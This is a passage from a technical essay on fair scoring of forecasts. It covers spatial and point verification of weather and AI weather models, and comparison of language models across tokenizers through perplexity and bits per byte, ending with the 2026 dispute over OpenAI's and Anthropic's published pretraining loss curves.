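Blurring can raise the FSS too, though less than it raises a score based directly on squared error. The Brier divergence skill score uses the same windows but divides by the error of a fixed reference forecast. When the forecast and observed fractions have a correlation of 0.5, a forecaster can gain about 0.1 on this score by making the forecast fractions more uniform, but only about 0.01 on the FSS. *A Generative Deep Learning Approach to Stochastic Downscaling of Precipitation Forecasts* (2022) found that small-scale noise also inflated the FSS for windows of intermediate width. The noise didn't seem to inflate a version of the FSS that uses the share of ensemble members above the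 threshold.

That ensemble version isn't proper either. Consider a single cell where the chance of a storm is q every day, and a forecaster who always reports p. Over many days, with the numerator and denominator averaged separately, the score approaches

2pq / (q + p²),

which is highest at p = √q. If the true chance is 25%, an honest forecaster scores 0.4, but one who reports 50% scores 0.5. The fault lies in the denominator, which contains the forecast. The numerator alone, which matches the earlier patch score for exceeding a threshold, is proper when the forecast fraction is the ensemble average.

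Other spatial methods also fail this test. One is SAL, which identifies rain areas as objects and compares their structure, amplitude and location. Pic and colleagues find that none of its three ensemble components is proper, because the method uses the forecast's mean in formulas that don't reward the right mean.

Forecasters can instead do the smoothing themselves and submit probabilities. A model that puts a storm in the first cell could assign a probability of one third to that cell and each of its two neighbours. If the storm occurs in the second cell, the one-term Brier scores add up to 0.67, compared with 1 for a forecast of no storm and 2 for the original sharp forecast. Because the Brier score is proper, a forecaster who knows how far storms usually stray gets the best expected score by matching the smoothing window to that distance. Roberts and Lean report that earlier researchers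 got better results from forecasts smoothed this way than from the raw forecasts.

### A grid box and a rain gauge

So far the observations have covered the same cells as the forecasts, but a rain gauge measures a single point. In its user guide, ECMWF tells forecasters to treat a grid value as an average over the box, not as the weather at the grid point. Even a perfect forecast of the average would therefore disagree with most gauges.

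Zsoter, Göber and Richardson (2007), in *Could a perfect model ever satisfy the forecaster?*, measured the error that a perfect grid-box forecast would have at individual rain gauges. They took daily rainfall from a dense network of European gauges, averaged the readings in each grid box, and used the average as the forecast of an imaginary perfect model. In one box about 80 km wide, nine gauges recorded between 2.1 and 8.2 mm, with an average of 3.8 mm. A forecast of 3.8 mm would have had a root-mean-square error of 1.8 mm at those gauges.

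They then used the perfect averages to forecast whether at least one gauge in a box would record more than 50 mm. When the number of warnings matched the number of events, the warnings caught fewer than half of the events. When the warnings caught 90% of events, about 70% of warnings were false alarms.

The equitable threat score compares hits with misses and false alarms after allowing for lucky hits, and a perfect score is 1. According to slides by Zsoter and colleagues, the best possible score for events above 50 mm in winter was barely 0.5, which they reached by warning when the box average exceeded about 30 mm. For events above 1 mm, the best score was about 0.8. The best possible score also varied with box size and between summer and winter, so 0.4 might be poor in one setting and close to the maximum in another.

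One solution is to average the gauge readings in each box before scoring, but few regions have enough gauges. With an ensemble, the evaluator can instead convert the box forecast into a point forecast by adding to each member a random amount that represents how much points differ from the box average. Suppose an ensemble correctly gives a box's average temperature a standard deviation of 1 °C, and temperatures at points in the box vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1 °C. If the two variations are normally distributed and independent, a thermometer reading has a standard deviation of 1.41 °C around the ensemble's mean.

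| Forecast | Scored against | Expected CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Box ensemble | box average | 0.564 |
| Box ensemble | thermometer | 0.818 |
| Box ensemble with added variation | thermometer | 0.798 |

Without the added variation, the ensemble looks overconfident because 24% of readings fall outside its 90% range. An evaluator who ignored the mismatch between grid boxes and thermometers would prefer a model whose box forecasts were too spread out, since the extra spread would happen to match the variation in the thermometer readings.

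The added variation should match each model's grid, because points differ less from the average of a small box than from the average of a large one. As with other extension rules, the resulting score partly reflects the quality of this variation estimate rather than the model itself. The variation is harder to estimate for rain, because gauges within a box differ much more in thunderstorms than in steady rain.

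### Why AI weather models blur their forecasts

Physical weather models calculate the atmosphere's future state from equations, whereas AI models learn from past weather. Most early global AI models learned from ERA5, an ECMWF dataset that reconstructs past weather on a 0.25° grid by combining observations with a physical model.

Developers often train these models to minimise squared error, so the double penalty affects the forecasts as well as their scores. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting Through a Modified Spherical Harmonic Loss Function* (2025) applies the argument about correlation to training. A model that can't predict where small features will be can lower its squared error by weakening them, which makes the map unrealistically smooth. The modified loss scores the strength of features separately from their position, so weakening features the model can't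 place no longer lowers the loss.

Another approach is to train an ensemble on the CRPS, as ECMWF did for a version of its AI model, AIFS. The first example, with rain in the second cell, shows why this can help. The next table compares the sum of the CRPS for the first two cells with the CRPS for their average, both in mm.

| Forecast | Two cells, added | Average of the two cells |
|---|---|---|
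| Sharp, wrong cell | 20 | 0 |
| No rain | 10 | 5 |
| Blurred | 10 | 0 |
| Half the members have the storm in each cell | 5 | 0 |
| Half have storms in both cells, half in neither | 5 | 2.5 |

The ensemble in the fourth row does better than the blurred forecast without blurring any single map. It can represent uncertainty by putting the storm in different places on different maps, so there is less need to weaken the storm.

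A CRPS calculated cell by cell can't distinguish the ensembles in the last two rows, because each cell's probabilities are the same in both. Yet every member in the last row has the wrong number of storms, either two or none. Developers who want realistic maps therefore need a further term, such as the CRPS of averages over larger areas.

### Which grid to score AI models on

AI and physical models use many different grids, so a comparison needs a common one. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a widely used benchmark for global models, uses conservative regridding to put every forecast and the reference data on a 1.5° grid before scoring. The World Meteorological Organization and ECMWF use the same spacing for standard evaluations. The benchmark uses a coarse grid to avoid penalising coarser models. The paper reports that errors differ considerably between scoring grids but that relative differences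 between models are consistent. It also warns against concluding that finer models are no more accurate.

A short calculation shows when the ranking should stay the same. If a large cell consists of equal small ones, the mean squared error over the small cells is

(error of the large cell's average)² + variance of the errors within the large cell.

Scoring on the coarse grid keeps only the first term. On the fine grid, a model with no detail inside the large cell has an additional penalty of s_o², the variance of the real weather there. For a model with realistic detail, the additional penalty is 2(1 − r)s_o², where r is the correlation between its detail and the real detail. The extra detail thus improves the fine-grid score only if r is above 0.5.

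Suppose a detailed model has a squared error of 0.90 on the coarse grid and a smooth model has 1.00. If the real variance within cells is 0.25 and the detailed model's predicted variation within cells has a correlation of only 0.2 with the real variation, the detailed model's error on the fine grid is 1.30 and the smooth model's is 1.25, so the ranking reverses. This seldom matters for quantities such as the height of a pressure level, because they vary little within a 1.5° cell, but it matters much more for rain and for wind near the ground.

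Recent evaluations use different grids. *One2N* (2026) presents an AI model with a spacing of 0.07°, about 8 km, and scores it mainly on an equally fine grid. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) interpolates a model's forecasts from about 1° to 0.25°. *Controllable Probabilistic Forecasting with Stochastic Decomposition Layers* (2025) coarsens ECMWF's physical high-resolution forecast, HRES, from 0.25° to about 1°. *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts of AI weather models* (2026) uses one grid for nine common variables and another for all other variables.

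| Evaluation | Grids of the forecasts | Scoring grid | Reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One2N* | 0.07°, 0.7° and others | 0.07°; also 0.25° | HRES analysis; ERA5 |
| *Half-precision inference* | 0.25°, about 1° | 0.25° | ERA5 |
| *Controllable Probabilistic Forecasting* | 0.25°, about 1°, 1.5° | about 1° | ERA5 |
| *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment* | 0.25° and others | 0.25° for nine variables, 1.5° for the rest | ERA5 |

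These choices can favour one side. Interpolating a 1° forecast to 0.25° adds no real detail, so the coarse model is penalised once for each small feature it lacks, while a finer model that puts the feature in the wrong place can be penalised twice. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) gives this as a reason not to rely on point-by-point scores when comparing a coarse AI model with a finer physical one. Averaging HRES to about 1° can instead favour the finer model, because it smooths the forecast and may reduce its small-scale errors, as *Controllable Probabilistic Forecasting* acknowledges. The choice matters less in *Half-precision inference*, which mainly compares 16-bit and 32-bit versions of the same model.

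### Whether the reference data change the ranking

The choice of reference data can affect a model's score as much as the grid does. Evaluators usually score a global model against an analysis, which is an estimate of the atmosphere's state that combines observations with a short forecast. Analyses differ between weather centres and models, and a model tends to agree best with the analysis it was trained on or started from.

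*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (2026) found that model rankings for extreme heat depended on the reference data, although at least one AI model appeared to outperform ECMWF's physical model against both ERA5 and ECMWF's own HRES analysis. The physical model scores worse against ERA5 than against the HRES analysis, and the two datasets differ substantially over mountains, partly because they use different grids. The study also compared 2022 readings from 5,778 weather stations with forecasts for the nearest land cell, but a station measures a single point while a forecast covers a whole grid cell.

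Switching from an HRES analysis at 0.07° to ERA5 at 0.25° changes both the reference data and the grid, so either could change how the forecasts rank. To separate the two effects, *One2N* includes a check that puts the forecasts and both analyses on the same 0.25° grid, keeps only the cells valid in every dataset, and calculates the errors against each analysis. Any change in ranking between the two sets of errors must come from the reference data.

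Even when forecasts share a grid and reference, pointwise error may not show which one represents the weather more realistically. *ExtremePhysBench* (2026) compares six AI models with GFS, the US physical model, on the physical structure of extreme events, including air circulation and the convergence of moist air. Two forecasts of the tropical cyclone Meari had similar errors but different scores for physical structure. For one heat event, a forecast with larger errors had the better structure.

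All six AI models scored above GFS for structure, and halving or doubling the tolerances didn't change this. But the main comparison used ERA5 as the reference, and GFS scored higher against its own analysis, especially for tropical cyclones. The benchmark includes that second result only for context, not to rank GFS against the AI models.

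## Language models with different tokenizers

A language model predicts text one piece, or token, at a time. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, and different tokenizers produce tokens of different lengths. The usual score for a language model is an average over tokens, so it depends on how many tokens the tokenizer makes from a text as well as on how well the model predicts that text.

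### Tokens and perplexity

Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with a vocabulary of single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary. After tens of thousands of repetitions, common words are single tokens, while rare words take several.

At each step, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. For a text of T tokens, t₁, …, t_T, the splitting rule makes the log score of the whole sequence a sum over the steps:

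L = −Σ ln p(t_i | t₁, …, t_{i−1}).

Dividing L by T gives the average loss in nats per token, also called the cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "chocolate" after the first three words, does the same for every other token, and averages the results. The exponential of this average, exp(L/T), is the perplexity, which skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* describes as the standard measure of how well such models predict a text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

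Suppose two models predict the same text of 1,000 bytes. Model A's tokenizer makes 200 tokens from it and model B's makes 250.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 200 | 250 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Perplexity per token | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| Total loss (nats) | 400 | 425 |
| Bits per byte | 0.577 | 0.613 |

Model B has the lower perplexity, but model A gave the text a probability about 72 billion (e²⁵) times as high. Model B's tokens are shorter and so easier to predict, but it has to predict 50 more tokens than model A. To match model A on the whole text, model B would need a loss of 1.6 nats per token.

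Adjusting for vocabulary size doesn't help, just as dividing by the number of outcomes didn't help with the weather forecasts. If model A has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and model B has one of 100,000, uniform guessing would give losses of 12.2 and 11.5 nats per token. Dividing each model's loss by its uniform-guessing loss gives 0.164 for A and 0.148 for B, so B, the worse model, still ranks first.

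Constants in published formulas also depend on the tokenizer. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) estimated that loss would approach 1.69 nats per token as models and training data grew. That would be 0.488 bits per byte with tokens as long as model A's and 0.610 with tokens as long as model B's.

### Bits per byte

To compare the models, the evaluator divides each total loss by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The usual choice is the length of the text in bytes. If the text has N bytes, then

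bits per byte = L / (N ln 2) = (T/N) × (L/T) / ln 2.

Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits, and T/N is the number of tokens per byte. For model A, this gives 0.2 × 2.0 / 0.693 = 0.577 bits per byte. This measure is the text equivalent of bits per dimension for images.

Because log scores correspond to code lengths, bits per byte is also a compression rate. A byte is eight bits, so a program that used model A's probabilities to compress the text could shrink it to about 7.2% of its original size. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) makes the same connection for training, where minimising next-token loss is equivalent to minimising the length of an optimal code for the data.

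Dividing by any other fixed length would rank the models the same way on this text. Bytes are convenient because people don't all count words and characters the same way. For example, some software stores "é" as one character, and some stores it as an "e" followed by an accent.

With several documents, the evaluator should divide the total bits by the total bytes. Averaging the documents' separate rates gives short documents extra weight, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model encodes a 100-byte document in 100 bits and a 900-byte document in 450, while another takes 60 bits for the first document and 540 for the second. The first model has the lower total, 550 bits against 600, but the higher average rate, 0.75 bits per byte against 0.60.

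### When bits per byte is a fair comparison

Both models must predict the same bytes. If one evaluator removes blank lines or changes line endings before scoring, the two models predict different bytes, even though both evaluators started from the same file.

The tokenizer must also be lossless, so that decoding the tokens restores the original text. Lowercasing the text is another case of coarsening. It merges "Polish" and "polish", so the model never has to predict which of them comes next. To score a case-sensitive model on the same task, the evaluator would have to sum its probabilities over every capitalisation of the text, which is impractical for anything longer than a few words.

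The scores for both models should either include the end-of-document marker or leave it out. Without the marker, L measures the probability that a document begins with the given text, whereas including it gives the probability that the document is exactly that text. If the log loss on the marker is 5 bits, including it adds 0.005 bits per byte for a 1,000-byte document but 0.1 for a 50-byte message. Some evaluators also leave out the first token because the model has nothing to predict it from, which can distort the comparison because it omits more text for a tokenizer with long tokens.

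Context, the earlier text a model can read, is harder to equalise because developers state its limit in tokens. A limit of 2,000 tokens covers 10,000 bytes for model A and 8,000 for model B. If the evaluator cuts a long text into separate blocks, each model must predict the start of every block without seeing what came before. Overlapping the blocks, and scoring only the tokens that have enough text before them, gives the same model a lower loss. To find out which model predicts better from the same information, an evaluator should give both the same number of bytes of context, but a comparison of the models as products can let each use its full limit. In either case, the evaluator should use the same rule for both models when dividing the text into blocks and choosing which tokens to score.

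### Unknown-word symbols

Older language models usually predicted whole words from a fixed vocabulary and replaced all words outside it with a single unknown-word symbol. For years, many researchers tested models on newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, in a version with a 10,000-word vocabulary, no capitals and one symbol for all numbers. The unknown-word symbol merges all rare words into one outcome, so a model gets full credit for predicting that some rare word comes next without predicting which one.

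Suppose a text of 1,000 words and 5,500 bytes contains 50 rare words. A model replaces each rare word with an unknown-word symbol, which it predicts with a probability of 5% each time. Each symbol then takes 4.32 bits to encode, and the other 950 words take 7 bits each. The total is 6,866 bits, or 1.25 bits per byte. If spelling out each rare word takes another 25 bits, the full text requires 8,116 bits, or 1.48 bits per byte. The lower figure is too low, even though it is measured per byte, because the model's predictions are not enough to reconstruct the rare words.

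A smaller vocabulary makes the score look even better. If every word is replaced by the same unknown-word symbol, the model predicts that symbol each time and has a perfect perplexity of 1, even though it doesn't predict which word comes next.

To correct this, the evaluator can add a second model that predicts the spelling of each unknown word letter by letter, and include its bits in the total. The evaluator can instead coarsen both models to the words they share, summing each model's probabilities for all other words into one unknown outcome. After coarsening, the two models may still condition on different histories, because one is given an unknown-word symbol where the other is given the actual word. Byte-pair tokenizers that start from all 256 possible bytes avoid the problem because they can represent any text.

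### One string, many token sequences

A tokenizer always cuts a given text in the same standard way, but the model usually gives some probability to other token sequences that spell the same text. For example, a vocabulary that contains "cats", "cat" and all the single letters can produce the word "cats" in three ways. The model's probability for a string s is the sum over all the token sequences t that decode to it:

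P(s) = Σ P(t).

Adding up these probabilities is called marginalising over tokenizations. If the model gives the three versions of "cats" probabilities of 0.01, 0.0008 and 0.0002, the string has a probability of 0.011 and a log score of 6.51 bits. Scoring only the standard token gives 6.64 bits. Leaving out the other sequences can never lower the log score, so the usual score is an upper bound on the string's true score.

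Summing exactly over all of a string's token sequences is seldom practical. If every possible piece of the string were in the vocabulary, a string of n bytes would have 2^(n−1) token sequences, or 512 for ten bytes. *Where Is the Signal in Tokenization Space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the sum is computationally hard in general for models that predict one token at a time.

Researchers have used sampling to estimate P(s), the total probability of a string s over all its tokenizations. They draw tokenizations t of s from a distribution Q and average P(t)/Q(t), which gives an unbiased estimate of P(s). The logarithm of this estimate tends to be too low, by Jensen's inequality, so the estimated loss is too high on average. The estimated gap between this loss and the loss under a single tokenization is therefore too small on average.

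Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You Should Evaluate Your Language Model on Marginal Likelihood over Tokenisations*, marginalised over tokenisations for English and German models. This could lower perplexity significantly, especially on text unlike the training data, where the models spread probability more evenly over the possible ways to split the words. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of models in *Should You Marginalize over Possible Tokenizations?* and found that marginalising changed log-likelihood by at most 0.5% in most cases, but by more for text with long, complex words. The change is often small partly because developers usually train a model only on standard token sequences, so it learns to give other tokenisations of the same text little probability.

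A gap of 0.5% would not change the ranking of models A and B. Even if it applied only to B, B's score would fall from 0.613 to 0.610 bits per byte, still well above A's 0.577. The gap matters when two models are within about 1% of each other, or when the text contains many unusual names, chemical terms or misspellings.

### From token probabilities to byte probabilities

More recent methods convert a model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte. Suppose a text begins with "ca". If the evaluator encodes these letters as the token "ca", the model may give "t" almost no probability as the next token, because "cat" was nearly always a single token in its training data.

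The conversion avoids this by including tokens that extend past the end of the text so far. Suppose the model's probabilities for the first token are 0.30 for "cat", 0.20 for "car" and 0.01 for "ca", and no other token begins with "c". The probability that the text begins with "ca" is then 0.51. If the model never continues the token "ca" with a "t", the probability that the text begins with "cat" is 0.30, so the probability of "t" after "ca" is 0.30/0.51 = 0.59. In general,

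P(next byte is b | s) = P(text begins with sb) / P(text begins with s).

When the evaluator multiplies these probabilities along a text, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the marginal probability that a document begins with that text.

*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives exact and approximate algorithms for converting token-level models to character-level ones. The approximate algorithm follows only the most probable token sequences. On four public models, it was accurate even with a small computing budget and significantly improved their bits per byte. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient conversion for models with byte-pair tokenizers. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2024) uses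 its conversion to combine models with different vocabularies, which works because every converted model predicts the same 256 outcomes.

Converting the models also lets the evaluator subtract one model's loss from the other's at every byte and see where each does better. With the original tokens, the evaluator can compare losses only over stretches of text that start and end at token boundaries in both tokenizers.

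### Comparing languages

Bits per byte can compare two models on the same text, but it can't show whether a model is better at one language than another. In UTF-8, the most common encoding for text, a basic Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two, and a Devanagari letter or common Chinese character three.

Bits per byte can differ between texts that a model predicts equally well. Serbian, for example, is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. In UTF-8, the word for water takes four bytes as "voda" and eight as "вода", so a model that needs 10 bits to predict it in either alphabet scores 2.5 bits per byte in Latin and 1.25 in Cyrillic. Perplexity per token has a similar fault. If a tokenizer cuts one language into shorter pieces than another, each piece tends to be easier to predict, which lowers the perplexity per token.

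Total bits on translations of the same text provide a better comparison across languages than bits per byte. Suppose an English text has 100 bytes and a model scores 0.80 bits per byte on it. The Russian translation has 190 bytes, and the model scores 0.45. The total is 80 bits for the English text and 85.5 for the Russian, so the model does slightly worse on the Russian despite the much lower bits per byte.

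Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018) took this approach for 21 European languages in *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* They divided every language's total by the same number, the length of the English version, and concluded that languages with complex word endings were harder to predict. The follow-up, *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019), used Bible translations in 69 languages and did not reproduce that result. Simpler properties of the texts seemed to matter more.

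An evaluator without parallel texts can use an average conversion factor. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, define the byte premium of one language over another as the ratio of the bytes needed to encode the same content in each, and calculate it for 1,155 languages. In the example, Russian has a premium of 1.9 over English, so 0.45 bits per Russian byte converts to 0.45 × 1.9 = 0.855 bits per English byte, the same result as comparing the totals.

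A model scored on a sentence and its translation is predicting two different outcomes. A sentence has many possible translations, and languages differ in what a writer must specify. For instance, Russian past-tense verbs show the subject's gender, while English ones don't. Even a perfect model could therefore need more bits for one version than for the other. Both outcomes could in principle be coarsened to their shared meaning, but nobody can list all the sentences with that meaning and add up their probabilities. It is safer to compare two models on each language separately.

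### The OpenAI and Anthropic loss curves

In late 2026, these problems became part of a public dispute between two leading AI developers. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's base models, which are language models that have not yet been trained with reinforcement learning to reason and act as assistants. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued for using perplexity to compare developers and as a basis for shared safety standards. Any common limit would need a measure that is comparable across companies.

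Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve, called loss "an excellent research tool", and described drawbacks to using it as a limit.

OpenAI's series covers 13 models from GPT-3.5 onward. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, reports that OpenAI scored them all on a fixed set of code that it had taken from its own codebase and held out of training. Raschka interprets the log-perplexity on OpenAI's chart as the average loss per token with natural logarithms, so the unit would be nats per token.

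oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Anthropic measured its models on its own code. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) adds that the heights of the companies' curves are not comparable because each company uses its own units. The table takes its GPT-3.5 figure from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and its other losses from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), which lists Anthropic's values without a unit.

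| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Text | held-out OpenAI code | Anthropic code |
| Unit | nats per token (Raschka's reading) | Anthropic's own |
| Earliest model | 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 0.313 (Claude 1) |
| Mid-2024 | 0.904 (GPT-4o) | 0.279 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Lowest released | 0.761 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 0.237 (Fable 5.2) |
| Internal, November 2026 | 0.732 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's numbers are about a third of OpenAI's, but they don't show whose models predict code better. If OpenAI's tokens average four bytes on its code, GPT-4o's 0.904 nats per token is 0.326 bits per byte. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.279 would be better than that if it were in bits per byte, but worse if it were in nats per byte, since it would then equal 0.403 bits per byte. Even in the same unit, the two scores would be for different code.

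Anthropic holds that only the trends are comparable. Oaoage describes this as comparing slopes and Faisal as comparing shapes. The difference matters because a slope has a unit, and a yearly fall of 0.1 nats per token is not the same as a yearly fall of 0.1 bits per byte. Percentage changes remove the unit, provided that each company kept its own unit fixed. OpenAI's loss fell by 15.8% from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's fell by 15.1% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2.

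Part of each model's loss is the entropy of the code it predicts, which no model can remove, so similar percentage reductions in loss don't show equal progress. Suppose one company's code has an entropy of 0.6 and its model has a loss of 0.9, while another's has an entropy of 0.1 and its model has a loss of 0.3. If both companies halve their model's excess loss, the part above the entropy, the first model's loss falls by 17%, to 0.75, and the second's by 33%, to 0.2.

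### The tokenizer change and the slope

Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's series, leaving out the internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's estimate of the speed-up as about 4 to 10 times.

Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the speedup was smaller. The loss fell from 0.313 to 0.279 between March 2023 and February 2025, or about 0.018 a year, and from 0.250 to 0.225 between April and November 2026, or about 0.043 a year. The second rate is only 2.4 times the first, although this calculation uses just the endpoints and includes an internal model.

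Part of the difference could come from OpenAI's change of tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, which has about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o switched to o200k, which has about twice as many. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for the switch. A larger vocabulary usually means longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so without a correction the chart would understate the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

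Suppose o200k needs 5% fewer tokens than cl100k for OpenAI's code. GPT-4o's 0.904 nats per token would then equal 0.859 per cl100k token, and its improvement over GPT-4, which scored about 0.91, would be 0.051 instead of 0.006. Spread over the roughly three years before 2026, the extra 0.045 would raise the early rate of improvement from 0.022 to about 0.036 a year. The later rate would become 0.148 in the same unit, about four times the early rate instead of about seven, which is still a large acceleration. The true effect on code may be smaller than 5%.

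Producing the whole fall in 2026 would take a much bigger change. To lower the loss from 0.904 to 0.761 per token without better predictions, a new tokenizer would have to cut the same code into 19% more tokens. Switching tokenizers once would also lower the loss only once, but OpenAI's loss kept falling from one model to the next. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data.

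OpenAI could resolve the tokenizer question without revealing any code, by publishing either each tokenizer's average bytes per token on this dataset or the whole series in bits per byte.

### What a shared measure would need

O'Shei (2026) objects in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that a model reading single bytes and one with a 100,000-token vocabulary will have very different losses even if they are equally capable. This is true of loss per token. If a byte-level model gave the 1,000-byte text above the same probability as model A, its loss would be 0.4 nats per token instead of 2.0. Both models would score 0.577 bits per byte, so the tokenizer is the easiest part of the problem to fix.

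O'Shei also points out that loss depends on the text, and changing the unit can't fix this. A model's loss on a text depends partly on how closely its training data resembled that text. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), who trained models on datasets from different years in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, decided not to compare them by loss on a fixed dataset. They used ten mostly multiple-choice tests instead, which made their results noisier. OpenAI's training data may more closely resemble OpenAI's style of code, and Anthropic's may more closely resemble Anthropic's, so each company's models could come first on that company's code.

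A fair comparison would therefore use text from neither company, written after every model's training data ends. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* shows that this is feasible for models that anyone can download. He measured the base models of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He normalised their log-perplexity to make it independent of the tokenizer, and used nine datasets newer than any model's training data, three each of web text, code and other material.

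Ivanov's scores on the three kinds of text correlated strongly. This partly answers another of Ord's criticisms, that OpenAI's choice of code favours recent models because developers now train them on more code. Correlations between single datasets were sometimes weaker, so a shared measure should combine several datasets. Ivanov warns that the results may not apply to leading companies' closed models.

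The evaluator would also have to fix the conditions described above, including context, end markers and the treatment of alternative token sequences. Diffusion language models would need special treatment because their published scores are often upper bounds on the loss instead of exact values. Each company would also have to report the loss from the same stage of training. 机器之心's account of Kaplan's argument lists several ways a developer could make the measured loss worse without weakening the finished product, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or testing on text in an unfamiliar format. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have an infinite loss on almost any English text but could still be very capable.

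Even a perfect measure of this kind would describe only the base model. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of 0.904, but on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, where higher is better, o1 scores 142.5 and GPT-4o scores 127. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 versus 0.902) but also a lower score (137 versus 149).

Neither company would have to share its code or its models with the other. According to 机器之心, both have committed to accepting independent evaluators who work inside the company. These evaluators could run the same private text through both companies' models. As a simpler first step, each company could score the same public model on its own code and publish the result in bits per byte beside its own models' scores. If the public model scored 0.40 on OpenAI's code and 0.36 on Anthropic's, readers would know that Anthropic's code was easier to predict for at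 least one model that neither company had trained. Each company's models would still have the advantage of being tested on code in a familiar style.
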